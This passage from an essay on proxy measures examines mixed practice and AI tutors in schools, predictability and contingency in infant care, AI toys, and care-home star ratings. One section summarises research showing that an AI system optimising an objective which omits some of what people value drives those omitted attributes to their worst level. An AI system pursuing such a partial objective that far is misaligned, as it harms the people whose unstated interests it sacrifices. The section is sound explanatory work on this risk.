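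The results also varied between pupils. Those whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average gained 0.54 on the termly tests, about twice the overall effect. On the year-end test, scores at the 20th percentile were 0.49 higher in the mixed classes than in the blocked ones, while those at the 90th percentile were 0.33 lower. So the average effect may be near zero because mixed practice helped weaker pupils and harmed the strongest. The extra difficulty of mixed practice helps only if it makes pupils think about something they still need to learn.

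### AI help during practice

A chatbot can do more of a pupil's work than a uniform worksheet does, because it can supply the answer as well as the method. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the effect on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school and reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper published in the journal PNAS in 2025.

The experiment covered about 50 classes in three grades, each with four 90-minute sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems, then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards the pupils' grades.

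During practice, one group of classes used only course notes and textbooks. A second had GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The table shows the first group's average score and the other groups' estimated scores, in per cent.

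| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised the practice score by 48 per cent but lowered the exam score by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled the practice score, yet its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had only their books. A school that ranked the three by practice score would put GPT Tutor first, which did no measurable harm, but it would also put GPT Base above textbooks.

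The pupils didn't notice the problem. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Both tutors also made practice scores more alike across pupils, so a teacher could easily have thought the weaker pupils were catching up, but this effect disappeared in the exam.

GPT Base could have harmed learning by giving wrong answers or by doing the thinking for the pupils. Pupils most often asked it for the answer. When the researchers sent that request ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT-4 was right only 51 per cent of the time. Practice scores were much lower on problems where it often made logical errors, as expected if pupils were copying from it. But those errors had no clear effect on scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the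 chatbot as a crutch.

A more accurate chatbot might widen the gap between practice and exam scores. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated gain in practice scores from GPT Base was about 36 percentage points, roughly the same as the gain from GPT Tutor. The estimated effect on exam scores was slightly negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, also found no significant difference between model versions in how much students learned.

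The Turkish exam followed practice within the same session, so it measured what pupils could do without help a few minutes later. The experiment doesn't show how either tutor affected learning after a month. GPT Base might have looked worse in a later exam if pupils who had copied answers forgot more, or better if later lessons let them catch up, as the Nigerian pupils in blocked classes may have done.

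Other experiments have found that AI help can improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received no help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the group without help in this experiment, the Turkish pupils without a chatbot still had their notes and textbooks. This makes the two results easier to reconcile, because AI help can be much better than no help without being better than a textbook.

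### Scripts and fidelity scores

Schools can also make the teaching uniform. NewGlobe, a company that runs low-cost private schools and supports public ones in several countries, gives teachers tablets with instructions for almost everything they do in class. *Nobel Economist Finds Stunning Student Gains in Standardized-Instruction Model Used Abroad* (Hess, 2022) describes scripts that specify when to call on a pupil, what to write on the board and how to hand out materials.

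A fidelity score measures how closely a teacher follows such a plan. If an observer checks for 20 prescribed steps, a teacher who carries out 18 scores 90 per cent. Another measure is the share of scheduled lessons that teachers complete, which averaged 77 per cent in the Nigerian schools that Kremer and colleagues studied. Researchers need such measures to tell whether an experiment failed because the method was bad or because the teachers never used it. For the 2020 trial of mixed practice, Rohrer and colleagues relied mainly on whether pupils had completed and corrected their problems. That is closer to learning than a record of what the teacher did, but pupils can correct a problem by copying the solution from the board.

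Strong evidence shows that scripted schooling can work. In *Can education be standardized?* (2022), Gray-Lobe and colleagues compared about 10,000 winners and losers of a scholarship lottery for NewGlobe's schools in Kenya. Two years at these schools raised test scores by the equivalent of 0.89 extra years of schooling for primary pupils and 1.48 for pre-primary pupils. These effects are exceptionally large for a programme on this scale. The spread of test scores also narrowed.

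The other main source is research on Direct Instruction, a family of American programmes that date from the 1960s and use scripted lessons. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stockard and colleagues covered 328 studies spanning half a century and found average gains of about half a standard deviation in reading and mathematics.

Neither result isolates the effect of the script. NewGlobe also supervises its teachers closely and collects daily data on lessons and attendance, and the lottery compared this whole package with whatever schools the other children attended. Direct Instruction also includes a carefully planned sequence of topics, frequent checks that pupils have understood and extra teaching for those who have not. A school that copied the lesson wording but left out the checks would have no good reason to expect the same gains.

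### Room to depart from the script

An experiment in NewGlobe's own schools gives better evidence of how much detail a script needs. *Instructional Coherence A/B Testing* (de Laat, Gray-Lobe and Sullivan, 2021) reports on second-grade mathematics lessons in 137 Kenyan schools. For a year, some teachers used guides that covered the same material at about half the usual length. Their pupils scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than pupils whose teachers had the full guides. Lower-performing pupils seemed to gain most, and the effect was largest in crowded classrooms.

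The shorter guides were meant to let teachers respond to their pupils, but they may also have worked because teachers with less to read could spend more time looking at the class. The researchers had little information on what happened in the lessons. These results come from conference slides, so they deserve less weight than results from a full paper. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that closer control of teachers always improves learning.

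Comparisons between countries suggest the same thing. The Center for Global Development summarises an analysis of teachers' guides from 13 countries, in which the largest gains came from guides that gave some detail but not a word-for-word script. For every ten percentage points more scripting, programmes improved reading speed by about 1.4 fewer correct words per minute, though this difference was not always statistically significant. The countries differed in many other ways, and those with the least prepared teachers may have chosen the most detailed scripts. Observers found that teachers adapted the lessons everywhere, and that their changes were more likely to be improvements when the guide was well designed.

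A fidelity score doesn't distinguish good adaptations from bad ones. Imagine a lesson with 100 moments at which the teacher can follow the script or do something else. The script suits the class at 80 of them. The first teacher below always follows it. The second departs from it only at the other 20 moments, when the class is lost, and helps at 15 of them. The third improvises at 20 moments without regard to the class, and 10 of these improvisations work.

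| Teacher | Fidelity score | Moments that suit the class |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every step | 100 | 80 |
| Departs when the class is lost | 80 | 95 |
| Departs at random | 80 | 74 |

Of the three teachers, the two with a score of 80 are the best and the worst. A head who insisted on complete fidelity would improve the third teacher's lessons and damage the second's. Whether this helped the school overall would depend on how many teachers of each kind it had. This may be why detailed guides seem most useful where teachers know little about the subject or how to teach it, as de Laat and colleagues suggest.

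Adapting work to each pupil doesn't guarantee learning either. It requires good information about the pupils, which teachers don't always have. De Laat and colleagues describe another experiment, covering 201 Kenyan schools, in which teachers in some of the schools chose an easier or a harder set of mathematics problems for each fourth-grade pupil, based on their own view of the pupil's ability. The estimated effects on scores were negative but not statistically significant.

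Standard lessons can also include varied practice. In the Nigerian experiment, teachers in both groups used tablet scripts, and the company introduced mixed practice in 28 schools by changing the problems in the script. This is a good use of uniformity, because every classroom benefits from a sound sequence of topics, correct explanations and lessons that actually take place. These matter most where pupils would otherwise get confused teaching or none, so standardising them can raise the minimum quality.

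Identical problems and easy answers are more likely to hide poor learning because they let pupils avoid decisions they will later have to make alone. A teacher can check for this a month after the lesson by setting one Pythagoras problem among unrelated ones, with no heading to identify it.

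## When more predictability stops helping: infants and their carers

Carers may wait years to see how well a baby develops, whereas a teacher can find out within a month whether pupils still know Pythagoras' theorem. In the meantime, carers often judge care by how steady it is. Care can be steady in at least four ways.

### Four measures of steady care

One kind of predictability is the carer's availability over time, meaning that the same person keeps coming back. According to attachment theory, which grew out of the work of the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, babies with consistently available and responsive carers tend to become securely attached to them. A simple score for availability is the probability that the same person will be looking after the baby at two randomly chosen times. If the mother provides 70 per cent of the care, the father 20 per cent and a grandmother 10 per cent,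 the probability is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If twelve nurses share the work equally, it is 1/12, or about 0.08.

Another kind of predictability concerns what the baby hears, sees and feels from moment to moment. *Early life exposure to unpredictable parental sensory signals shapes cognitive development* (Davis, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) explains how to measure it. Coders watch ten minutes of play and record when the mother talks or laughs, touches or holds the baby, or shows the baby a toy while the baby looks at it. Each of these three signals is either on or off, which gives eight combinations, including no signal. The researchers count how often each combination follows each of the others. When one mother was talking and touching her baby at the same time, her next combination was touch alone in 79 per cent of cases.

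From these proportions they calculate an entropy rate, which measures how uncertain the next combination is:

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that combination j comes after combination i, and πᵢ is the share of changes that start from i. If each combination always leads to the same next one, H is 0. If there are always two equally likely next combinations, H is 1. A change must lead to one of the seven other combinations, so H cannot exceed log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Holmberg, Kataja and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable maternal sensory signals in caregiving behavior*, found an average H of 0.89 among 133 Finnish mothers playing with their eight-month-olds. That is equivalent to choosing between about 1.9 equally likely options (2 to the power 0.89), so ordinary mothers' signals are far from random.

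Contingency is how closely one partner's behaviour follows the other's. Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues (2010), in *The origins of 12-month attachment*, measured it by coding videos of mothers and babies second by second. In simplified form, their method fits an equation such as

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·yₜ₋₁ + noise

where x is how positive the mother's expression is, y is how positive the baby's is, and t is the time in seconds. The number b measures contingency. If b is 0.2 and the baby's expression brightens by one point, the mother's will on average be 0.2 points brighter a second later than it would otherwise have been. The number a measures how well the mother's own expression predicts what it will be a second later, which we can call self-predictability. (Beebe and colleagues call it self-contingency.) A second equation with the roles reversed gives the same two numbers for the baby.

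The last kind is keeping the same timetable. A nursery can measure this with a clock, but family researchers usually rely on questionnaires. *Mutual Sensitivity Between Caregivers Predicts Infant Affective State During Video Chat* (Roche, Piper and colleagues, 2026) mentions new questionnaires that cover day-to-day consistency in both affection and household routines. If researchers add the two scores together, a home where dinner is often late could get the same total as one where affection is inconsistent.

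The table gives an example of poor care that would score very well on each measure.

| Measure | What researchers score | Poor care with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether the same person keeps caring for the baby | One person is always there but ignores the baby |
| Signal predictability | How uncertain the carer's next signal is | The carer talks, touches and falls silent in a fixed order, whatever the baby does |
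| Contingency | How well the baby's behaviour predicts the carer's a moment later | The carer mirrors every grimace of a crying baby |
| Timetable | The share of activities that start on time | Staff wake a sleeping baby for a scheduled feed |

Sensitivity, which differs from all of these, is how well a carer notices a baby's signals and responds to them suitably and promptly. Trained observers usually rate it from a video. Holmberg, Kataja and colleagues (2022), in *The Connection and Development of Unpredictability and Sensitivity in Maternal Care*, compared these ratings with entropy rates in 356 pairs of mothers and toddlers and found only a modest correlation. Mothers with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were less sensitive on average, but their signals were no less predictable.

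### The case for predictable signals

A carer who holds a baby steadily and announces each spoonful in the same rhythmic voice helps the baby know what is coming. Werchan, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Unpredictable caregiving is associated with disrupted neurophysiological measures of attention*, contrast this with a carer who looks at a phone between some spoonfuls and shouts across the room between others. That carer's baby may find it harder to anticipate what happens next and therefore to pay attention.

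They tested this idea with 104 three-month-olds in New York. Each baby played with a parent for five minutes, and the researchers calculated the parent's entropy rate. The baby also watched a video of *Sesame Street* characters while the researchers recorded its heart rate and brain activity. A baby's heart normally slows during concentration. It slowed less in babies with less predictable parents, by about 0.26 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra entropy. A brain rhythm that normally strengthens during attention showed a similar association (0.24), as did variability in the baby's resting heart rate (0.25).

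However, babies with unpredictable parents spent about as long concentrating as the others. Werchan and colleagues suggest that these babies may have compensated for less efficient attention, and that the physiological measures are a better guide to its quality. This is plausible, since earlier research had linked the same measures to better memory. But the study did not test what the babies learned from the video, and the three associations were only moderately strong evidence on their own, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.041.

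Other studies have followed children for longer. Davis and colleagues measured the entropy rates of 71 mothers when their babies were 6 and 12 months old, then gave the children a memory test at age six and a half. Children of less predictable mothers made more errors. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.32, so entropy accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in scores. The association was only slightly weaker after the researchers adjusted for social background and maternal sensitivity.

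The Finnish study of 133 mothers found a smaller association with effortful control, the ability to direct one's attention and behaviour. The mothers rated their children at age five on statements such as "Is good at following instructions". Effortful control correlated at −0.17 with the mother's entropy rate when the child was eight months old, so entropy accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. The association was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the mother's finances, her own effortful control, her sensitivity and the child's sex.

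Noise in the entropy rate probably weakens such correlations. Davis and colleagues report that rates from the two halves of a ten-minute session correlate at only 0.5. The usual formula gives a reliability of about 0.67 for the whole session. Spearman's correction for attenuation would raise the Finnish correlation from −0.17 to about −0.21, which is still small.

Holmberg and colleagues also compared the 15 per cent of children with the most unpredictable mothers with the rest. These 20 children averaged 5.10 for effortful control on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.53 for the others. The difference was still just significant after adjustment (p = 0.047). This could mean that unpredictability does little harm until it is severe, but the researchers described the comparison as exploratory, and they chose the 15 per cent cut-off to match the share of mothers with low sensitivity scores.

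A larger study, *Unpredictable maternal signals and developmental profiles of child executive function* (Takio, Peura and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different pattern. It divided 838 children from the same Finnish birth cohort into three groups according to tests of memory, self-control and flexible thinking between the ages of eight months and five years. About 14 per cent were below average throughout. The other two groups were average on most tests, but one, with 30 per cent of the children, did better on a working-memory task at age five.

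Mothers in that group had an average entropy rate of 0.90, while the average in each of the other groups was 0.94. So predictability distinguished the children who did well on one memory task from everyone else, but not the below-average children from the average ones. Takio and colleagues report large effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.68 standard deviations. These standard deviations are probably those of estimates of each mother's underlying predictability, which vary less than single measurements. The gap of 0.04 is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of single measurements in the smaller Finnish study.

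All these human studies are correlational. A mother who finds it hard to control her own attention may play erratically with her baby and also pass on genes that make self-control difficult. Poverty could affect both the mother's behaviour and the child's development. A restless baby might also make its mother less predictable. Statistical adjustment helps only with factors that researchers have measured well, and Holmberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for genetic influences.

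Experiments on rats and mice provide better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers give the mothers too little nesting material, which makes their care fragmented and unpredictable. Their pups later do worse on memory tests and take less interest in rewards. Swapping pups between mothers shows that genes cannot explain the difference. But a shortage of nesting material might also stress the mother or leave the pups cold, so the order of her actions may not be the only cause. In monkeys, Davis and colleagues found an association in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant in a sample of only 21 mothers and infants.

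Very erratic signals are probably bad for babies, then, though the effect within the ordinary range is likely small. The studies provide little information about extremely predictable carers. In the smaller Finnish study, the lowest entropy rate was 0.41, well above that of a fixed sequence. Using data from these mothers to predict the effects of near-perfect regularity would risk extremal failure. Werchan and colleagues cite experiments in which seven- and eight-month-olds preferred patterns of intermediate complexity and predictability. They also warn against treating predictability as simply good, since some variation is inevitable and probably helps babies adapt.

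### Tight and loose coordination

Contingency is the measure with the most direct evidence that a high score can be a bad sign. In *Rhythms of Dialogue in Infancy*, Jaffe, Beebe and colleagues (2001) measured how closely four-month-olds and adults coordinated the rhythms of their voices, then assessed the children's attachment and cognitive development at 12 months.

Science News' *Babies may thrive on wordless conversation* reports that the babies who became securely attached had shown modest coordination. Those with either the loosest or the tightest coordination, with both their mothers and strangers, had emotional and social problems at age one. But babies who had coordinated tightly with a stranger in the laboratory were ahead intellectually. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that high coordination can go with better or worse development, depending on the outcome measured, the partner and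 the place. So there is no single best level of coordination for a nursery to aim for, even if it could measure coordination perfectly.

Beebe and colleagues filmed 84 mothers and their four-month-olds playing face to face, and coded more kinds of behaviour: gaze, facial expression, voice, touch, and head and body position. At 12 months, they assessed the babies' attachment with the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure in which the mother briefly leaves the baby and then returns. Securely attached babies generally seek comfort from her and then settle. Resistant babies seek comfort but also angrily reject it, while disorganised babies behave in confused or contradictory ways. Too few babies avoided their mothers for the researchers to analyse them separately.

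The table shows some of the ways in which pairs whose babies later became insecure had differed from those whose babies became secure.

| Attachment at 12 months | Higher at 4 months | Lower at 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | How closely the baby's face and gaze followed the mother's | How closely the baby's face and gaze followed the mother's touch; the baby's self-predictability |
| Disorganised | The self-predictability of the mother's face | How closely the mother's face and gaze followed the baby's; the baby's self-predictability |

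Mothers in the resistant group tended to touch their babies intrusively and to loom towards them. Beebe and colleagues describe the mother chasing and the baby dodging. These babies watched their mothers' faces vigilantly but tuned out their touch. If researchers averaged the babies' high contingency with their mothers' faces and their low contingency with touch, the two could cancel out and the pair would look ordinary.

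The disorganised group shows most clearly that a carer can be predictable without being responsive. These babies were often very distressed, and their mothers sometimes responded with a smile or a look of surprise. The mothers' faces changed less from one second to the next than other mothers' faces did, and followed their babies' expressions less closely. In the equation, a was high and b was low. The baby could predict its mother's face quite well from how her face had looked a moment earlier, but its own crying had little influence on her expression.

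The common summary of these findings, that a moderate level of contingency is best, fits the 2001 results on attachment better than the 2010 ones. In the 2001 study, babies at both ends of one scale had problems. In the 2010 study, insecurity went with high contingency for some behaviours and low contingency for others, and the researchers say their hypothesis was only partly supported. The mother's contingency, which many theories treat as central, had the fewest links with later attachment.

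The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Jaffe and Beebe worked on both studies, and *On the Origins of Disorganized Attachment and Internal Working Models* (Beebe, Lachmann and colleagues, 2012) draws on the 2010 research, so it is not an independent replication. With only 84 pairs and so many combinations of behaviour to compare, some of the differences may be due to chance. Another review of research on synchrony, a broader measure of how well partners coordinate, found that more synchrony was associated with better outcomes for children.

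A relation that rises and then falls can explain some of these disagreements. Suppose five groups of babies have contingency scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their average scores for secure attachment are 4, 7, 8, 7 and 4. Across all five groups, the correlation between contingency and security is zero. Researchers who studied only the first three groups would find a correlation of 0.96 and might recommend as much contingency as possible, while those who studied only the last three would find −0.96 and might recommend the opposite.

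Even if moderate contingency is best, that doesn't mean carers should be unpredictable. The babies with the loosest coordination had problems too. A mother can be less than perfectly contingent in an orderly way, for example by finishing a song when the baby briefly looks away. Choosing her responses at random would also lower her contingency, but would give the baby nothing to learn from.

Tight coordination may also be a symptom of trouble. Jaffe proposed that some babies time their vocal rhythms rigidly to ease anxiety about the interaction. If so, teaching their mothers to respond more loosely would improve the score without removing the source of the anxiety. This would be causal Goodhart, like the nursery that hands out stickers for lining up.

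### Mismatch and repair

Tight coordination could also be harmful because it gives a baby few chances to recover from misunderstandings. In the 1980s the psychologist Edward Tronick and a colleague proposed that mothers and babies constantly move between matched states, in which their behaviour and emotions fit together, and mismatched ones. For example, a mother may lean in to continue a game just as her baby turns away to rest. If she sits back and waits, the baby may soon turn back to her. Tronick calls this return to a matched state reparation, or repair.

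On this view, mismatches are normal, and when they are repaired, babies learn that an interaction can recover and that their own signals make a difference. Provenzi, Scotto di Minico and colleagues (2018) note in *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance* that perfect synchrony may therefore be neither possible nor desirable. Babies benefit from being able to predict that things will soon come right when they go wrong, but they don't need to predict their mother's every move.

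The total time a pair spends matched is a poor measure of repair. Suppose two mothers each play with their babies for two minutes, and each pair is mismatched for a total of 30 seconds. The first pair has six mismatches of five seconds each, and the second has one that lasts 30 seconds. Both pairs are matched 75 per cent of the time, but the first recovers six times as fast, and its baby experiences six recoveries.

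Provenzi and colleagues found that researchers measure repair either by how often a pair returns to a matched state or by how long the average mismatch lasts. Either measure could fail as a target. A mother could raise the number of repairs by interrupting her baby more often, just as people in Hanoi farmed rats for the bounty. If the interruptions were short, they would also lower the average length of a mismatch. Neither measure is useful without some idea of why the mismatches occurred.

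Most research on repair uses the still-face procedure. A mother plays normally with her baby, then briefly keeps her face blank and stops responding before resuming play. Babies typically protest or withdraw when she stops. Her blank face is almost perfectly predictable, like the scale jammed at 17 kilograms, but nothing the baby does can change it. This is good evidence that babies expect their partners to be responsive as well as regular.

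The evidence that repair helps development is more limited. Provenzi and colleagues found only four eligible studies of it, with 46 to 75 babies each, and all four used the still-face procedure. *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* cites earlier findings that the time a pair takes to repair a mismatch is related to how babies regulate their behaviour and stress hormones. But babies who calm down easily are easier to reconnect with, so quick repairs may partly result from good self-regulation.

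### A strict timetable with changing staff

A residential institution for babies can keep strictly to a timetable while the staff change constantly. Bottles come at eight, baths at ten and naps at noon, but a baby may meet a different adult each time. Its punctuality score would be excellent, but if twelve staff shared the work equally, its availability score would be only 0.08.

These two kinds of consistency can conflict because interchangeable staff make it easier to keep to a timetable. If any of the twelve can give the eight o'clock bottle, it will arrive on time even when someone is ill. If each baby has one main carer, her absence disrupts the day. Contingency can conflict with the timetable too. A carer who feeds babies when they are hungry will give some bottles at half past seven and others at nine.

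In the best-known attempt to change such institutions, a Russian and American team trained staff in St Petersburg and reorganised their work. The team aimed to give each child fewer carers, who would stay longer and respond more warmly. *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* reports that the programme had positive effects lasting up to six years.

The team later helped introduce a similar programme in Kazakhstan. According to *Case report: Improving quality of care in Kazakhstan institutions*, 25 local professionals attended training three times over six months. The sixteen topics included attachment, responsive care, the effects of trauma and how to change an institution. The trainers also gave them materials for teaching other staff.

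Such programmes usually change several things at once. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children*, a review of this research, lists fewer carers for each group, fewer children for each carer, more care from one main carer, and a regular, uninterrupted "family time". Suppose an institution reduces the number of carers for each group from twelve to four and halves the number of children each carer looks after at a time. If the carers share the work equally, availability rises from 0.08 to 0.25, but each child also gets about twice as much adult attention. Either change could explain an improvement in the children's development.

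To separate the effects of steadier staffing and smaller groups, researchers would need to compare institutions that have one, the other, both or neither. Adding training as a third factor would make eight combinations. Each combination would require several institutions, because a single one might do well thanks to an exceptional director. Even then, it would be difficult to tell whether steadiness matters in itself. A carer who sees the same child every day learns what each cry means, so steadier staffing probably also makes her more responsive.

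Programmes that trained carers without such reorganisation give some evidence of what training can do alone. *Sustainability of effects and secondary long-term outcomes* followed up a two-week workshop for carers in institutions. A year later, the carers still reported less maltreatment of children and less approval of violent discipline, but people who have been taught that hitting children is wrong may be less willing to admit to it. According to the review of interventions, workshops without supervision often fail to improve carers' skills. Training with observation, feedback and coaching works better, though it is still unclear how much this helps the children.

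An institution can improve while keeping its timetable. Regular meals and sleep may well be good for babies, and they help staff plan their day. But if managers judge the institution mainly by punctuality, they will have little reason to pay for the steadier staffing and smaller groups that make individual attention possible.

### Machine companions

A machine could easily do well on three of the four measures. It can work without shift changes, start every story on time, and repeat the same sequence of sounds and lights with an entropy rate of zero. Contingency is harder, because the machine must first detect what the child is doing.

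Adults can still respond to a baby through a screen. Roche and colleagues recorded 137 video calls in which 47 babies, each with a parent beside them, interacted with a grandmother. The babies were more likely to be alert and content when both adults were responding sensitively to them, though this made no clear difference to whether baby and grandmother looked at the same thing together. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends minimal screen time for children under two but makes an exception for video calls, where the other person can respond to the child.

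In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson worried that children might come to prefer robot nannies to people because the robots are more predictable, but on the whole she expected little psychological damage. The effect probably depends largely on how much human company the machine replaces. A child who spends most of the day with a talking toy, instead of half an hour, has far fewer chances to deal with people who are tired, distracted or busy, and to learn how to repair a misunderstanding with them.

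So far, AI toys seem more likely to fail by responding badly than by responding too perfectly. In a University of Cambridge study of 14 children, reported in March 2026, the toy failed mainly by misreading them. Such mismatches are useful to a child only if someone repairs them. A parent who misunderstands can see the child's face fall and try again, but a toy that doesn't detect its mistake will carry on.

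A study of 14 children is too small to show how common such failures are or whether they affect development, and there appears to be no long-term evidence either way. Researchers could start by recording how often a toy misreads a child and how long the interaction takes to recover, as they already do with mothers and babies.

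## Measured work displaces unmeasured work: ratings of care homes

In homes for old people, as in institutions for babies, keeping to a timetable leaves staff less time to respond to someone in distress. A rating that covers only the timetable can therefore make residents worse off, even if nobody falsifies the figures.

### Ten hours of staff time

Suppose the staff of a small care home have ten hours a day to divide between two kinds of work. They spend x hours keeping the routine, such as serving meals and running baths on time. They spend the other 10 − x hours responding to residents, for example by sitting with someone who is frightened or finding out why someone else won't eat. Residents need both, so let their wellbeing be

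√(x(10 − x))

An inspector sees only the routine and gives the home a rating of x.

| Hours on routine (the rating) | Hours responding | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A home that starts with two hours of routine is chaotic, and pursuing the rating improves the home until it reaches five hours. After that the rating keeps rising while wellbeing falls, slowly at first. The tenth hour lowers wellbeing from 3 to 0, but the sixth lowers it only from 5 to 4.9, so managers who looked for harm early on would find almost none.

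This result depends on the total staying at ten hours. If a better rating brought in enough money for two more hours, the home could spend eight hours on routine and four on responding, and wellbeing would be about 5.7. The two kinds of work must also compete for time, which they don't when a carer chats to a resident while helping her dress. Wellbeing falls to zero only because the formula multiplies the two amounts. If wellbeing were √x + √(10 − x), it would fall from about 4.5 at five hours of routine to 3.2 at ten. The rating must also keep rising with extra routine. If it stopped rising at five hours, the home would have no reason to go further.

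### Paying for one task out of two

Economists used to be puzzled that so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation that applies even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs include several tasks, and tying pay strongly to a measured task draws effort away from tasks the employer can't measure.

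In the simplest case, a carer is willing to work ten hours and doesn't mind how she divides them. On a fixed wage, she will divide them as the home asks. If the home adds a bonus for each hour of routine work, even a tiny one, she will stop responding and spend all ten hours on routine work, because that earns her the most. If the residents' wellbeing depends on both tasks, as in the example, the best bonus is zero.

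Most carers mind what happens to residents, which softens this conclusion. Suppose a carer values one unit of wellbeing as much as £1 of pay. With no bonus she chooses five hours of routine. A bonus of 75p per hour of routine moves her to eight, and one of £1.33 moves her to nine. However large the bonus, she would never give up responding altogether, because in this formula the last few minutes of it are worth too much to the residents. The damage therefore depends on the strength of the incentive relative to the carer's own concern, which is why some people propose weaker incentives as a remedy.

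### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general version for AI systems. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine pursues that objective as far as it can.

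The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and about 6.4 units each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 18.8. If the designers tell it to increase only revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and wellbeing drop to zero.

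Their first theorem is that if such a process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. In the care home, that means ten hours of routine and none of responding. The lowest possible value may still be tolerable. If the law required at least four hours of responding, the home would stop at six hours of routine, where wellbeing is still 4.9.

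The second theorem gives the conditions under which the value to the person is certain to fall below any given level. For every level of value, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns make the first condition likely, because each additional unit of revenue is worth less compared with what the system gives up for it. In the care home, the loss is limited because hours of responding can't fall below zero.

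Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show why pursuing an incomplete objective often helps at first. If the objective contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, and the machine wastes nothing, small improvements in the objective are real improvements. At two hours of routine, a little more routine adds four times as much wellbeing as the same amount of extra responding. At eight hours, extra responding adds four times as much as extra routine. Harm is therefore no longer guaranteed if the person can revise the objective in time.

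The theorems assume that the machine optimises its objective as far as possible. People who run care homes rarely go that far, because their consciences, their habits and residents' families restrain them. We therefore need evidence to tell whether ratings do harm in practice.

### How a nursing home earns its stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes how the ratings are calculated.

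A home's overall rating starts with health inspections. Inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year, spend several days in the home and give it penalty points for each fault, up to 175 for a widespread and immediate danger to residents. These points determine an inspection rating of one to five stars. The home then gains a star for a five-star staffing rating or loses one for a one-star staffing rating. The same rule applies to its rating on 15 quality measures, such as falls, pressure ulcers and antipsychotic use. The total must stay between one and five stars, and a home with a one-star inspection rating can gain only one star. A home with a three-star inspection rating can therefore end up with anywhere from one to five stars overall.

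A change in one measure can alter a home's overall rating. CMS divides homes into ten equal bands by the percentage of long-stay residents who receive antipsychotics, and awards from 15 points for the worst band to 150 for the best. A home in the fifth-worst band gets 75. If its total across all the quality measures is 1,450, it has four stars for quality. Moving to the best band would raise the total to 1,525, just over the 1,523 threshold that CMS set for five stars in October 2022, and add a star to the home's overall rating.

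This is a much broader measure than a punctuality score, and inspectors look at residents' rights and quality of life as well as kitchens and medicines. But CMS cautions in its *Five-Star Quality Rating System* that no rating can cover everything, and gives specialised dementia care and how easily a family can visit as examples. The inspection is the only part of the rating that relies mainly on outsiders seeing the home. For staffing and most quality measures, CMS depends on records the homes submit.

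### Staff who are there for the inspection

Until 2018, homes reported on a form how many staff had worked in the two weeks before the annual inspection. CMS then switched to payroll records covering the whole year. Kaiser Health News, a US news service, found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing figures under the new method, with an average drop of 12 per cent.

Some homes may have entered false figures on the old form, but accurate figures could also mislead. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable*, used the payroll records to track daily staffing. Staffing tended to rise around inspections and drop afterwards, and it was much lower at weekends. A home that brought in extra nurses for the fortnight before an inspection could report their hours accurately and still look better staffed than it usually was.

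CMS has since closed some of these gaps. In July 2022 it added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating, and in 2023 it announced that homes with missing or incorrect staffing data would get the lowest possible score for turnover. Payroll records are harder to falsify than a form, but they show only how long carers were at work, not how they spent that time.

### Diagnoses that remove residents from the count

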